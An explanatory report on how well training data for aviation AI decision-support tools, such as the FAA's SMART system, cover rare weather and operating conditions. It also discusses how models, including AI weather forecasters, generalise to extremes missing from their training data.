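# Training data for rare weather and operating conditions in aviation AI: measuring coverage and testing generalisation

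## Aviation decision support, weather regimes and the terms used here

An aviation decision-support system is software that recommends or informs an action that a human then takes or rejects. Airline dispatchers use these systems to choose routes, traffic managers use them to decide how many landings an airport can accept in the coming hours, and controllers get warnings from them when two flights are heading too close together. Many newer systems use machine learning. Developers fit a model to past records of weather and traffic, and the model applies the patterns in them to new situations. Only a small part of these records covers storms, ice, fog and disrupted operations, when bad advice does the most harm. Anyone who builds or approves such a system therefore has to check whether the data cover these conditions well enough and whether the model performs well in them.

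### Models that forecast and models that advise

Most of these systems depend on a forecasting model and an advice model. The forecasting model predicts wind, cloud, visibility and rain hours or days ahead. Some forecasting models solve the equations of atmospheric physics, and others learn from decades of past weather. The advice model combines the forecast with the flight schedule, the open runways and the staff on duty to produce something a person can act on. This may be an arrival rate (the number of landings per hour that an airport will accept), a route around a line of storms, or a conflict alert (a warning that two aircraft will probably pass too close).

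Errors in the forecast carry over into the advice. For example, a hypothetical airport can land 40 aircraft an hour in clear weather and 24 in fog. The forecast predicts that the fog will clear at nine, so the advice model recommends 40 arrivals an hour from then on. The fog stays until eleven. Over those two hours, 32 more aircraft arrive than the airport can land, and they have to circle or divert. The advice was right for the forecast the model was given. If the forecast had instead predicted that the fog would last longer than it did, 16 landing slots an hour would have gone unused while passengers waited at other airports, which is also expensive but doesn't leave aircraft in the air short of fuel.

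Weather affects conflict alerts through the wind. Controllers normally keep aircraft at cruising height at least 5 nautical miles apart. If the headwind is 20 knots stronger than forecast, the software's prediction of an aircraft's position 15 minutes ahead will be off by that same distance.

A small forecast error can also have a large effect, because many aviation rules set thresholds. If a landing requires 550 metres of visibility, a forecast of 600 metres when the actual visibility is 500 would wrongly indicate that the landing is permitted. Developers may train an advice model on recorded weather observations because these archives are easy to get, but in service the model receives forecasts, which are sometimes wrong. A model trained only on observations has not learned to allow for forecast errors. Training it on archived forecasts, as originally issued, avoids this problem.

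The advice model also makes errors. A perfect forecast of freezing rain does little to help a model whose training records contain almost no freezing rain. A tester can separate the two sources of error by running the advice model twice over the same past days, once with the observed weather and once with the forecast issued at the time. Errors in the first run come from the advice model, and the difference between the runs shows roughly how much error the forecast adds.

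### SMART, a system now in use

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and runs its air traffic control, began using a system of this sort on 21 September 2026. The system is called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories). The FAA had announced the contract in June, in *MODERN SKIES* (2026), together with a companion system that supplies the underlying traffic data. Air Space Intelligence, a Boston startup, makes SMART under a 12-year, $875 million contract. It beat the much larger Palantir and Thales to the award, according to The Air Current's *FAA awards key $875 million air traffic management contract*. Dispatchers at Alaska Airlines have used the company's Flyways software since 2021. Flyways suggests more efficient routes and leaves the choice to the dispatchers, as Rose (2026) describes in *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's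 airspace*.

SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing. It uses them to predict where demand will exceed capacity and recommends changes to schedules and routes hours or days in advance, as Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool*. Before the launch, Flying Magazine reported that officials hoped for predictions up to six months ahead. Nobody can forecast a particular day's fog that far ahead, so such a prediction has to be based on how often fog has occurred at that time of year, and its accuracy is limited by the quality of that record.

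In *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*, Pope (2026) reports that FAA specialists in Washington review SMART's data and send recommendations to the agency's national command centre in Warrenton, Virginia, which passes them to the facilities responsible for the affected airspace. Local managers there decide whether to act, and controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. SMART is therefore a planning tool, and a bad recommendation from it would more likely cause delay, congestion and extra work than a collision, although congestion and extra work in a storm are still safety concerns.

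SMART will also be used routinely in bad weather. *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the plan was to use it first to reschedule flights cancelled by bad weather. The FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, lists faster recovery from weather among the benefits, but gives no figure for how much errors in the weather forecast carry over into the recommendations.

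On 9 October more than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA to suspend SMART, writing that "we have not seen any safety evaluation and testing reports". They also asked how well it performs in severe weather, with degraded data and during outages. Representative Don Beyer was among them, although a conversation with the head of the FAA had eased some of his worries a week earlier, as *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) reported. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy answered the critics by calling SMART essentially "dumb AI" and stressing that controllers stay in charge. Rose mentions other sceptics, who doubt that a tool for airline dispatchers will scale up to the busiest and most complex airspace in the world.

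On 10 November the FAA announced that it was extending SMART to the airspace of all 22 US en route centres, which handle aircraft between airports. Ryan (2026) noted in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* that the announcement did not address the questions about testing and training. Two weeks later House Democrats were still asking for details of the safety testing, according to Ryan's *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (2026). As far as the public record shows, the FAA had published nothing by early December 2026 on how SMART performs in unusual weather, though it may well have such results internally.

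The results the FAA has published concern efficiency. In its first 50 days, SMART helped to reroute 180 flights around Washington, fewer than four a day, with an average saving of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. The FAA gave no breakdown by weather. The lawmakers also asked about a planned 90-day evaluation period. Counted from 21 September, that period would end on 20 December, so its results would cover a single autumn, with no summer thunderstorm season and hardly any winter.

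### Constraints, and how weather changes them

The inputs to SMART include what the FAA calls operational constraints. A constraint is anything that limits which aircraft, or how many, can use a runway or a piece of airspace. Five kinds matter most in this report.

Visibility minima are the lowest visibilities at which a crew may attempt a given approach. They depend on the runway's landing aids, the aircraft's equipment and the crew's training. The most basic category of instrument landing typically needs about 550 metres of visibility along the runway, but crews with the most advanced training and aircraft equipment can land with far less on the best-equipped runways. The same fog may therefore prevent half the arrivals from landing but not the others.

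A crosswind limit is the strongest wind across the runway in which an aircraft may take off or land. The limit varies by aircraft type and airline, and it is lower when the runway is wet or icy, so a wind that is acceptable in the morning may be too strong after an hour of sleet.

Runways close for repairs, snow clearance or a disabled aircraft. A closure reduces the airport's capacity and may remove the only runway that points into the wind. Airspace restrictions close an area for a military exercise, a rocket launch or a head of state's travel. Flights go around the area in clear weather, but they may have no route left if a line of thunderstorms blocks the way.

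The weather changes the effect of an equipment outage more than it changes the effect of any of these. If the radio beam that guides aircraft down to a runway fails in clear weather, pilots can land by eye with little disruption, but in fog the same failure can shut the runway.

A rare condition is a state of weather, traffic or equipment, or a combination of these, that the tool may meet in service but that few or no training records contain. The weather itself need not be rare. A wet runway, a 25-knot crosswind and a second runway under repair are each ordinary, but together they can leave some aircraft types with no runway they can use, and five years of records may not include a single hour when all three occurred.

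### An invented airport and the basic terms

The table applies all this to the two-runway airport from the fog example, using invented figures. The airport's managers want an arrival-rate adviser, software that recommends how many landings to accept in each coming hour. The developers have five years of hourly records of weather, runway status and actual landings.

| Condition | Share of hours | Hours in five years |
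|---|---|---|
| All records | 100% | 43,800 |
| One runway closed | 3% | 1,314 |
| Thunderstorms | 2% | 876 |
| Low visibility | 0.5% | 219 |
| Freezing rain | 0.05% | 22, in 4 episodes |

The developers divide the records into three parts. They fit the model to the training data and use the validation data to compare versions of the model and choose its settings. They keep the test data back until the end, to estimate how the finished model will perform on hours not used to build it. Maintaining performance on such hours is called generalisation. If the developers look at the test result, change the model and test again, the test data have become validation data and the estimate is too optimistic. Aviation engineers also use "validation" in an older sense, to mean checking that a system does what its users need. The "operational validation" that The Air Current reports for SMART this autumn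 sounds like a trial in service rather than the use of a validation data set.

The 22 hours of freezing rain are hard to divide between training and testing. They come from only four episodes, and hours from the same episode closely resemble each other because the same air mass sits over the same airport, so they amount to nearer 4 independent examples than 22. The developers can't train on all four episodes without leaving none for the test, and holding back two leaves the model only two to learn from.

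A weather regime is a recurring type of weather situation with its own typical relations between variables. Summer thunderstorms and winter fog are two regimes, and both can reduce visibility to 800 metres. In a thunderstorm, low visibility comes with gusts and heavy rain and often ends within half an hour, while in fog it comes with almost no wind and can last all morning. The right arrival rate for the next three hours is therefore quite different, even though the visibility reading is the same. A model trained mainly on low visibility in thunderstorms may learn that it soon passes and wrongly apply this to fog. A dataset with 219 hours of low visibility may therefore cover one regime well and another hardly at all.

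The operational design domain (ODD) states the conditions under which a machine-learning component is meant to work, as parameters with ranges and, where possible, distributions. It is needed to judge whether the data are sufficient. For the adviser, it might include visibility from 100 metres upwards, crosswinds up to 35 knots, temperatures from −15 to 40 °C, and one or two open runways, with the share of hours expected in each part of those ranges. Regulators' requirements for such components start from a statement of this kind.

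Coverage is how well a data set spans the ODD, and it has two parts. Completeness is whether every relevant condition and combination of conditions in the ODD appears in the data. Representativeness is whether conditions appear in the proportions set out for the ODD. The five-year record is probably close to representative, because it shows what happened at that airport, but it is incomplete wherever a relevant combination never occurred. A collection with 100 hours of every combination would be complete but unrepresentative, since freezing rain would appear as often as sunshine. Developers who add storm hours to help the model learn make the data more complete but less representative. This can be sensible in training data, but in test data it distorts the overall error rate unless the tester weights the hours back to their real frequency.

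An edge case is an input with one parameter at the limit of its range, such as a visibility of 100 metres on an otherwise quiet day. A corner case has several parameters at their limits at once, such as a visibility of 100 metres, a 35-knot crosswind and one runway closed. Some corner cases hardly ever occur, and a developer who looks for data on them may be wasting effort. For example, strong wind usually breaks up fog, although blowing snow can combine strong wind with low visibility.

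The more troublesome gaps often lie away from the limits. Low visibility with a closed runway is an ordinary enough morning. If the two were independent, the expected number of such hours would be the product of their shares and the length of the record:

0.005 × 0.03 × 43,800 ≈ 7 hours

Seven hours in five years could all come from two foggy mornings. For freezing rain with a closed runway, the same calculation gives about 40 minutes. It also assumes that weather and runway closures are independent, which is probably wrong. Airports prefer to schedule repairs for fair weather, which would lower the true figure below seven hours, but snowfall both reduces visibility and closes runways for ploughing, which would raise it. The developers can find the true figure only by counting the hours in the record.

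## Why models fail in conditions their training data barely contain

The arrival-rate adviser at the invented airport has at most four episodes of freezing rain to learn from, 22 hours out of 43,800. So few examples would be a problem under any method, but the usual ways of training and scoring a model make it worse, as do the decisions controllers made during the recorded period.

### Rare hours hardly change the average loss

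Training adjusts a model's internal numbers to make its loss as small as possible. The loss is a measure of error, averaged over all the training records. If we group the records by condition, the average becomes a weighted sum:

L = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₖLₖ

Each p is the share of hours that fall in a condition, and the matching L is the average loss in that condition. Suppose the adviser recommends a seriously wrong rate in half of all freezing-rain hours. Freezing rain makes up 0.05% of the record, so these failures add

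0.0005 × 0.5 = 0.00025

or 0.025 percentage points, to the overall error rate. If the adviser also fails in 2% of all other hours, it scores 2.02% overall. An adviser that handled freezing rain perfectly would score 2.00%. On a test set of one year, chance alone would typically move the result by about 0.15 percentage points, six times the difference between them.

The same arithmetic applies to training. Eliminating every freezing-rain failure lowers the loss about as much as cutting the failure rate in all other hours from 2% to 1.975%. A flexible enough model can do both, but with so few episodes it may memorise the 22 hours, which won't help in the next ice storm. Unless the developers weight errors by harm, an unsafe rate in freezing rain also adds no more to the loss than a needless delay on a sunny afternoon.

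Real aviation data can be more lopsided than this. For *AIR-VIEW*, Mourning, Wang and Murray (2025) collected 147,182 images from FAA weather cameras for training models to estimate visibility from photographs. About 80% of the images show visibility of 9 miles or more, and only 28 show less than one mile. A model could get all 28 wrong and lose less than 0.02 percentage points of accuracy. *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* (Carpenter, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar imbalance in the training data for HRRRCast, an AI storm-forecasting model from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. More than 90% of the training samples are low-intensity events, so the researchers gave intense rain and strong radar echoes up to three times the normal weight.

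### Squared error and missing peaks

Models that predict a quantity, such as wind speed or landings per hour, often learn by minimising the squared error. When the outcome is uncertain, the best single prediction by this measure is the average of the possible outcomes. For an outcome Y and a prediction a, the expected squared error is

E[(Y − a)²] = Var(Y) + (E[Y] − a)²

The variance doesn't depend on the prediction, and the other term is zero only when a equals the mean.

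Suppose fog at an airport has an even chance of clearing by nine, which would allow 40 landings an hour instead of 24. A model trained to minimise squared error will predict 32, which is eight too many if the fog stays and eight too few if it clears. Nobody would choose 32 as a plan, but the model predicts it because its expected squared error is 64, compared with 128 for either 24 or 40.

Training a model to minimise squared error distorts its predictions of peaks most, because it leads the model to predict the mean. If the crosswind has a one-in-five chance of reaching 35 knots and will otherwise stay at 10, the mean is 15 knots. A dispatcher who sees only that figure cannot tell that the runway may become unusable. Minimising absolute error instead does not fix this, because the model then predicts the median, which here is 10. The less the outcome can be predicted from the inputs, the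 closer the best prediction is to the long-run average. This tendency, which statisticians call regression to the mean, is strongest in the conditions the model has learned least about.

*Stop using root-mean-square error as a precipitation target!* (2025) makes a related criticism of rainfall models. Squared error implicitly assumes symmetric, bell-shaped errors, which rainfall does not have, so it penalises models too little for missing rare heavy rain and can even lead them to predict negative amounts. In *MLEAP*, a 2024 report for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues list unsuitable training objectives among the common mistakes that harm a model's performance.

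Low predictions for extreme events are weak evidence against a model. If the correct mean forecast for the crosswind is 15 knots, and a tester looks only at the hours in which it reached 35, the forecast will seem 20 knots too low every time. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, point out that even an ideal forecast of the mean falls further short as the tester selects more extreme outcomes. A fairer test is whether the model gave the extreme a sensible probability, which requires a model that predicts probabilities. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Integrated Prediction and Distributionally Robust Optimization for Air Traffic Management*, built one for 30 large US airports. It assigns a probability to every possible number of landings in each quarter of an hour, so its forecast for a foggy morning could have one peak for fog and another for clear weather.

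### Changes in frequency and changes in relation

A model can also fail because conditions in service differ from those in the training period, a problem called distribution shift. Here x stands for the inputs (weather, runways, schedule) and y for the outcome. The data follow a joint distribution, P(x, y) = P(y|x)P(x), and it matters which part changes. The definitions in the table follow *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), and the examples are invented.

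| Type of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x), how often each input occurs | P(y\|x) | One winter brings 200 hours of low visibility, where 44 a year is normal |
| Concept shift, or concept drift | P(y\|x), the outcome for a given input | P(x) | New landing aids allow 30 landings an hour in fog that used to allow 24 |
| Label shift | P(y), how often each outcome occurs | P(x\|y) | Conflicts between aircraft become twice as common but look the same on radar |

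More data from ordinary days would not prepare the adviser for the foggy winter or the new landing aids. Its accuracy in fog depends mainly on how many separate periods of fog it has learned from, and another 10,000 hours of sunshine would add none. After the airport installs the landing aids, more records from before the change only add evidence for 24, which is now the wrong answer.

If the record lacks an important variable, the relation between the inputs and the right answer can appear to change even when the airport has changed nothing. For example, the landing rate in light snow depends on how many snowploughs are working. If the record has no column for ploughs, the adviser learns the rate for a normal crew. On a day when half the crew is ill, the inputs look the same but the correct rate is lower. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) describes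 such shifts as common in tabular data because of missing variables and hidden confounders (unrecorded factors that influence both the inputs and the outcome). The old data may then contain little information about the new situation.

The right repair depends on the type of shift. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024) reports an experiment on a model that estimates an aircraft's position relative to a runway from camera images. The model's mean squared error was 0.17 before any shift. It rose to 0.885 when the experimenters degraded the camera and to 0.771 when they moved the aircraft to a new runway. Retraining on all the images with equal weight helped somewhat. The largest improvement came from replacing the camera in the first case and giving recent images more weight in the second.

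Some conditions never occur in the training data, so they lie outside what mathematicians call the support of the training distribution. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the training distribution does not determine P(y|x), the probability of an outcome given the inputs, for these conditions. Analysing the training distribution therefore cannot reveal whether that relation has changed. They get round this by comparing outcomes at new inputs with those at nearby training inputs, but that requires some outcomes from the new conditions. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) describes a similar limit for testing. A tester can imitate a foggy winter by counting each recorded fog hour several times, but cannot imitate freezing rain with a closed runway this way if the record contains no such hour.

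In the AIR-VIEW benchmark, Mourning and colleagues trained a standard image network on artificial pictures of foggy roads, in which visibility never exceeds 250 metres. Its average error was about 1.6 metres on more pictures of that kind, but 4.75 miles on the FAA camera images, where visibility is often 10 miles or more.

### Cues that hold only in common weather

Models use whatever inputs predict the outcome in the training data, including some that work only in the usual weather. Suppose nearly all fog at the invented airport forms overnight as the ground cools, then clears a few hours after sunrise. An adviser could predict the clearing time quite well from the clock alone. Fog that drifts in from the sea can last all day, but an adviser that relied on the clock would still raise the arrival rate at ten in the morning.

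Another adviser might have learned to use wind direction and humidity, and would handle both kinds of fog. If the test data contain only a few hours of sea fog, the two advisers will get almost the same score, and the developers will have no reason to prefer the better one.

This problem is known as underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that models with equivalent scores on ordinary test data could behave quite differently in stress tests, which use specially chosen inputs, such as data that differ from the training data in a specific way. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes a way to train several models that perform alike on familiar data but differently on unfamiliar data. It concludes that all but the simplest tasks are underspecified to some extent, and warns that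 a good result on unfamiliar data can be an accident.

*On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) reports that stress tests in medical imaging and clinical prediction have since created a demand for methods that keep models consistent with what experts already know. In aviation, developers could require that the recommended arrival rate never rises when visibility falls and everything else stays the same. This rule would exclude some bad models, but it wouldn't distinguish between the two fog advisers, which predict different times for the visibility to improve.

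However, *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) notes that in image classification, language modelling and question answering, a model's score on ordinary test data is a very strong predictor of its score on shifted data. Improving ordinary performance is therefore often worthwhile even for unusual conditions. This correlation helps developers choose between models, but the better model may still be unsafe in freezing rain, and a score averaged over a large shifted data set can hide that just as an ordinary score can.

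### Outcomes that past decisions hid

Controllers slow or divert traffic in storms. If they allow 20 landings in an hour, the archive will show at most 20, and nobody finds out whether 28 would have been safe. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it with the standard example of bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, the court never learns whether that person would have returned for trial.

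Even on a clear day, the record shows throughput (how many aircraft landed), but the adviser needs capacity (how many could have landed). Wu and colleagues tried to estimate capacity by keeping only periods when the airport seemed to be working at its limit. Their signs of this were an unusually high number of landings, landings at or below 80% of scheduled demand, or long delays. They concede that this method may underestimate capacity in severe weather. The arrival rates published by the FAA are not a definitive measure of capacity either, because traffic managers set them conservatively.

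An adviser that copies the controllers' caution may be wasteful, but it need not be dangerous. It becomes dangerous when the controllers acted on something they could see but the record leaves out, a complication that *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also raises. Suppose controllers at the invented airport cut the rate to 20 landings an hour in 800 of the 876 thunderstorm hours. In the other 76, they held it at 36 because they could see the storm moving away, and all 76 hours went smoothly. If the record has no column for the storm's direction, the adviser learns that 36 landings an hour has always gone smoothly in thunderstorms.

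How often would 36 landings have caused trouble across all 876 hours? If the other 800 would also have gone smoothly, the answer is never. If every one of them would have gone badly, it is

800 / 876 ≈ 91%

The record is consistent with both answers and everything in between. Doubling the archive to ten years of the same operation gives 1,600 hidden outcomes out of 1,752, and the upper limit is still 91%. A larger archive makes the estimate for the storms that were moving away more precise, but it adds no information about the storms that stayed. *Hidden Tails* (2026) calculates such ranges for the worst outcomes and shows which extra observations would narrow them most for a given cost.

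The usual statistical correction gives extra weight to the cases that were unlikely to appear. If controllers keep the high rate in one storm hour out of ten, the analyst counts that hour ten times. This works only if every kind of storm has some chance of getting the high rate. When a storm is directly over the runway, every controller cuts the rate, so there are no high-rate hours to reweight. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this holds for expert decisions in general, and that the more consistently experts agree, the less the standard correction can recover.

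The same problem affects testing. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), a medical study, warns that scoring a model only on patients whose outcomes are known can bias the estimate of its performance. The study uses experts' judgements of what would have happened to the remaining patients. Experienced controllers could make similar judgements about past storms, but these would still be informed guesses.

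Air traffic control sometimes collects the missing outcomes by sending one aircraft, called a pathfinder, to try a route that storms have closed. In *Collaborative Decision-Making and Optimal Utilization of Pathfinding Flights during Convective Weather*, Choi, Idris and colleagues (2026) describe a Delta flight that tried to reopen a closed exit point from New York's airspace on 31 July 2024. The attempt failed because the weather forced the flight towards another exit. Failed attempts are valuable as training data because ordinary archives contain so few of them. But in their model, controllers look for a pathfinder only once the weather seems to be improving, and a crew may refuse, so even these flights reveal little about storms at their worst.

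### Confidence in unfamiliar conditions

These failures matter more because models often remain confident in unfamiliar conditions, so a dispatcher can't rely on low confidence to show when to ignore them. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a common type of neural network classifier gives high confidence almost everywhere far from its training data. Such a network divides its inputs into regions and applies a linear formula in each. The outermost regions have no outer limit, so the scores keep growing with distance and the stated probability approaches 100%.

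Suppose the adviser uses only temperature and is trained on a record from the invented airport, where cold mornings are usually dry and clear and few temperatures fall below 0 °C. It estimates that the log-odds of the normal arrival rate being safe are 0 at 10 °C and rise by 0.2 for each degree below that. The log-odds are then 2 at 0 °C, a probability of 88%, and 5 at −15 °C, a probability of 99.3%. The adviser gives the higher probability at the temperature for which it has less data, even if the runway is covered in ice.

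This picture may be too simple for networks that take in thousands of inputs, such as the pixels of an image. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) argues that examples with only a few inputs are a misleading guide to these networks, because a deep network filters its input for features relevant to the task, and its confidence can fall when those features are weak or combine in unfamiliar ways. An adviser that uses a dozen weather readings is closer to the simple case. But image models have trouble too. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), who study runway detection in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, note that deep networks are often overconfident when they are wrong. They add that a model may handle some unfamiliar inputs correctly and fail on familiar ones, so an unfamiliar input is only a rough sign of an error.

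Another way to measure confidence is to train several copies of a model and see how much they disagree. Gallant and Wilson (2026), in *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong*, tried this with ten copies of a model that predicts river flow in western Canada. At ordinary flows, the typical error was about twice as large as the spread between the copies implied. At flows above anything in the training record, it was 18 times as large as implied. Some of that may come from the river gauges, which are also less accurate in extreme floods. The spread ranked the predictions fairly well, with more disagreement where errors were larger, but it didn't show how large the errors were.

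Models trained on the same records can make the same mistakes, which don't show up as disagreement between them. For example, ten models trained on the same few episodes of freezing rain could all wrongly recommend 30 landings an hour.

A model's probabilities can also be right for each place but wrong for several places at once. Howard and Barnes (2026), in *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?*, trained a model to forecast sea level at eight points on the US East Coast. It had some skill at every point, but it captured how sea levels at those points vary together less well than random draws from past years did. In a simplified simulation of the atmosphere, increasing the training data from under one year to the equivalent of 170 years did not close the gap. Dispatchers depend on similar relationships between airports when they choose an alternate. If fog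 has a 10% chance of closing each of two airports, the chance of losing both is 1% if the closures are independent and 10% if they always happen together.

### Whether models can carry physics into rare conditions

A model might not need many examples of extreme weather, because rare weather obeys the same physics as common weather. It might learn enough about how air, heat and moisture interact from millions of ordinary examples. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that larger models and larger training sets tend to improve both accuracy and the reliability of stated confidence on unfamiliar data.

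Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that AI weather models implicitly learn how small, fast processes affect large weather systems. But they list among the models' known failures an inability to forecast gray swans, which are extreme events that are physically possible but absent from the record. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) reports success on record-breaking heat, but says more work is needed to explain why such models do well or fail on extremes.

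Even a clear success would help the forecasting model more than the advice model, because snowplough crews, runway closures and controllers' caution follow local rules and habits that a model can't work out from physics. For the weather itself, researchers can test the argument directly by deleting the extreme events from a model's training data, retraining the model and checking whether it can still forecast them.

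## How AI weather models perform on extremes outside their training data

Most global AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reanalysis from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). A reanalysis is a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model, so it has no gaps, even over oceans with few instruments. Developers take about 40 years of it and train a neural network N to turn the state of the atmosphere at one moment into the state 6 to 24 hours later, as Hassanzadeh and colleagues describe:

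x(t + Δt) = N(x(t))

The state x lists quantities such as wind, temperature and pressure at many heights all over the globe. A five-day forecast takes 20 six-hour steps, with the model's output from each step used as the input to the next. Most of these models contain no equations of motion, so they have to learn to forecast hurricanes from the hurricanes and other weather in the archive.

Deterministic models produce a single forecast. Developers often train them on squared error, which pulls the forecast towards the mean. Probabilistic models produce an ensemble, a set of perhaps 50 forecasts for the same period. The share of these forecasts that contain a storm serves as the storm's probability. ECMWF's physics-based forecasts include HRES, a single high-resolution forecast, and IFS-ENS, a 50-member ensemble. Researchers usually compare AI models with one of these two.

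### Deleting the strongest cyclones

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues removed strong cyclones from the training data of the AI model FourCastNet and tested whether it could still forecast them. They identified strong cyclones by their low air pressure at sea level. They removed every moment in the 1979–2015 ERA5 record when the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which was a quarter of the data and roughly every moment with a Category 3, 4 or 5 cyclone. To check that the smaller data set was not itself the problem, they also trained a version that kept all the strong cyclones but lacked a random quarter of the data. Two more data sets each lacked the strong cyclones of a single ocean basin.

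Researchers trained five copies of the model on each of the five data sets and tested them on the 20 Category 5 cyclones of 2018–2023.

| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|
| Everything | Fairly accurate, though somewhat too weak |
| Random quarter removed, strong cyclones kept | About as good as with everything |
| Strong cyclones removed everywhere | Pressure barely falls below 980 hPa, where Category 5 means about 970 or less |
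| Strong cyclones removed in the Western Pacific only | Every tested storm there intensifies, and 3 of 13 forecasts are about as good as with everything |
| Strong cyclones removed in the North Atlantic only | Every tested storm there intensifies, but less accurately than with everything |

Hurricane Lee's winds strengthened by 85 miles per hour in a single day in 2023. Almost all the forecasts from models trained on strong cyclones predicted that Lee would reach Category 5, but about a day late. Models without such training predicted that Lee would weaken at first, and none of their forecasts took its pressure below 980 hPa within five days. Starting these forecasts later didn't help. When given a storm already stronger than any in its training data, the model weakened it towards the strengths in that data.

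The usual scores did not reveal this failure. The models trained without strong cyclones did as well as the others on global weather, on weaker cyclones and even on the paths of the Category 5 storms, which depend mostly on common large-scale winds. A tester who checked only these results would have approved a model that forecast a Category 3 storm whenever a Category 5 was coming.

The reduced data still contained many pressures below 988 hPa outside the tropics, where winter storms often reach such values. Those storms draw their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones draw theirs from the heat released when water vapour condenses. Wind and pressure are related differently in the two, and the winter storms did not help the model with tropical cyclones. Counting low-pressure records would therefore have made the data appear to cover the strongest cyclones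 when it did not, much as counting low-visibility hours can mix up fog and thunderstorms.

Some researchers propose building physical laws into the models to improve their forecasts of unseen extremes. Sun and colleagues checked one such law, the balance between pressure and wind that holds in real cyclones. Forecasts from both the model trained on all the data and the model that failed broke this law within about 200 km of the storm's centre. Breaking it therefore can't explain why only one model failed, although enforcing it might still improve both.

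This is the cleanest experiment on the question because the researchers knew exactly what was missing from the training data, but it covers only one model and one hazard. The researchers expect other AI weather models to behave similarly because they learn in much the same way, though they call this speculation.

### Dubai's rain and learning from other places

In April 2024 a storm over Dubai brought 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, averaged over a square 100 km across. The highest 12-hour total in the training data for that area was 33 mm. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) estimates that such a day occurs about once in 150 years. Yet two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the storm well.

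The researchers describe two ways an AI model could do this. One is extrapolation from weaker events at the same place to an intensity that place has never had. The other is translocation, in which the model applies what it learned from events elsewhere that were at least as strong and formed in a similar way. They call an event a regional gray swan if it is unprecedented where it happens but the training data contains similar events at least as strong elsewhere, and a global gray swan if it is stronger than any similar event anywhere.

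Dubai's storm was a regional gray swan. It came from the kind of cyclone that brings rain to much of the Northern Hemisphere, and the training data contained many similar storms with as much rain or more. To find out whether GraphCast relied on these, the researchers trained it further on data that capped the rainfall of similar storms outside the Dubai area at 30 mm in 12 hours but left Dubai's records unchanged. GraphCast's forecast for Dubai dropped to slightly above 30 mm, whereas the cap should have made no difference if the model had been extrapolating from local storms. It still predicted the winds and pressure correctly, and its global accuracy over 72 test dates hardly changed.

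Capping rainfall is cruder than deleting the storms, because it shows the model powerful storms with falsely low rainfall. This may teach it a wrong rule as well as remove a right one. The result shows that rainfall in other places can govern the forecast for Dubai. Retraining GraphCast from scratch without those storms would have been stronger evidence, but the researchers judged it too expensive.

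They also looked at five of the heaviest rainfalls from such storms in 2020–2023, each with 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours. GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at between 30 and 60 mm, even though its training data included a storm with 126 mm. A few examples in the archive were evidently not enough, but rarity is only part of the reason. Neural networks also tend to smooth out small, intense features, especially in longer forecasts. A third model, FuXi, predicted about 25 mm for Dubai five days ahead but 44 mm one day ahead. The storm was equally rare in the training data both times, so smoothing must explain most of the difference.

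During the storm, the northward wind and the humidity over Dubai were both high, but each was within its local range. Only their combination, the amount of moisture moving north, was unprecedented. Checking the two variables separately would have found nothing unusual.

If translocation also works for freezing rain, having only four episodes matters less for the invented airport's forecasting model, because it can learn from ice storms elsewhere that form in the same way. This would help the arrival-rate adviser much less, since landing rates depend on local practice.

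At least one study suggests that generative models can go beyond their training data without such help. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes a rainfall generator trained without the 96 most extreme storm periods, including Hurricane Harvey. The generator still produced storms more extreme than those in its training data. But its developers instructed it to produce an extreme storm, whereas a forecasting model has to predict one without being told that it is coming.

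### Records of heat, cold and wind

Deletion experiments take a lot of computing, so most researchers test existing models on weather more extreme than any in the training data. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026), Zhang, Fischer and colleagues collected every temperature and wind speed over land in 2020 that went beyond the 1979–2017 extreme for its location and calendar month. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Many of these came from neighbouring points in the same heatwave or storm, so there were far fewer separate events.

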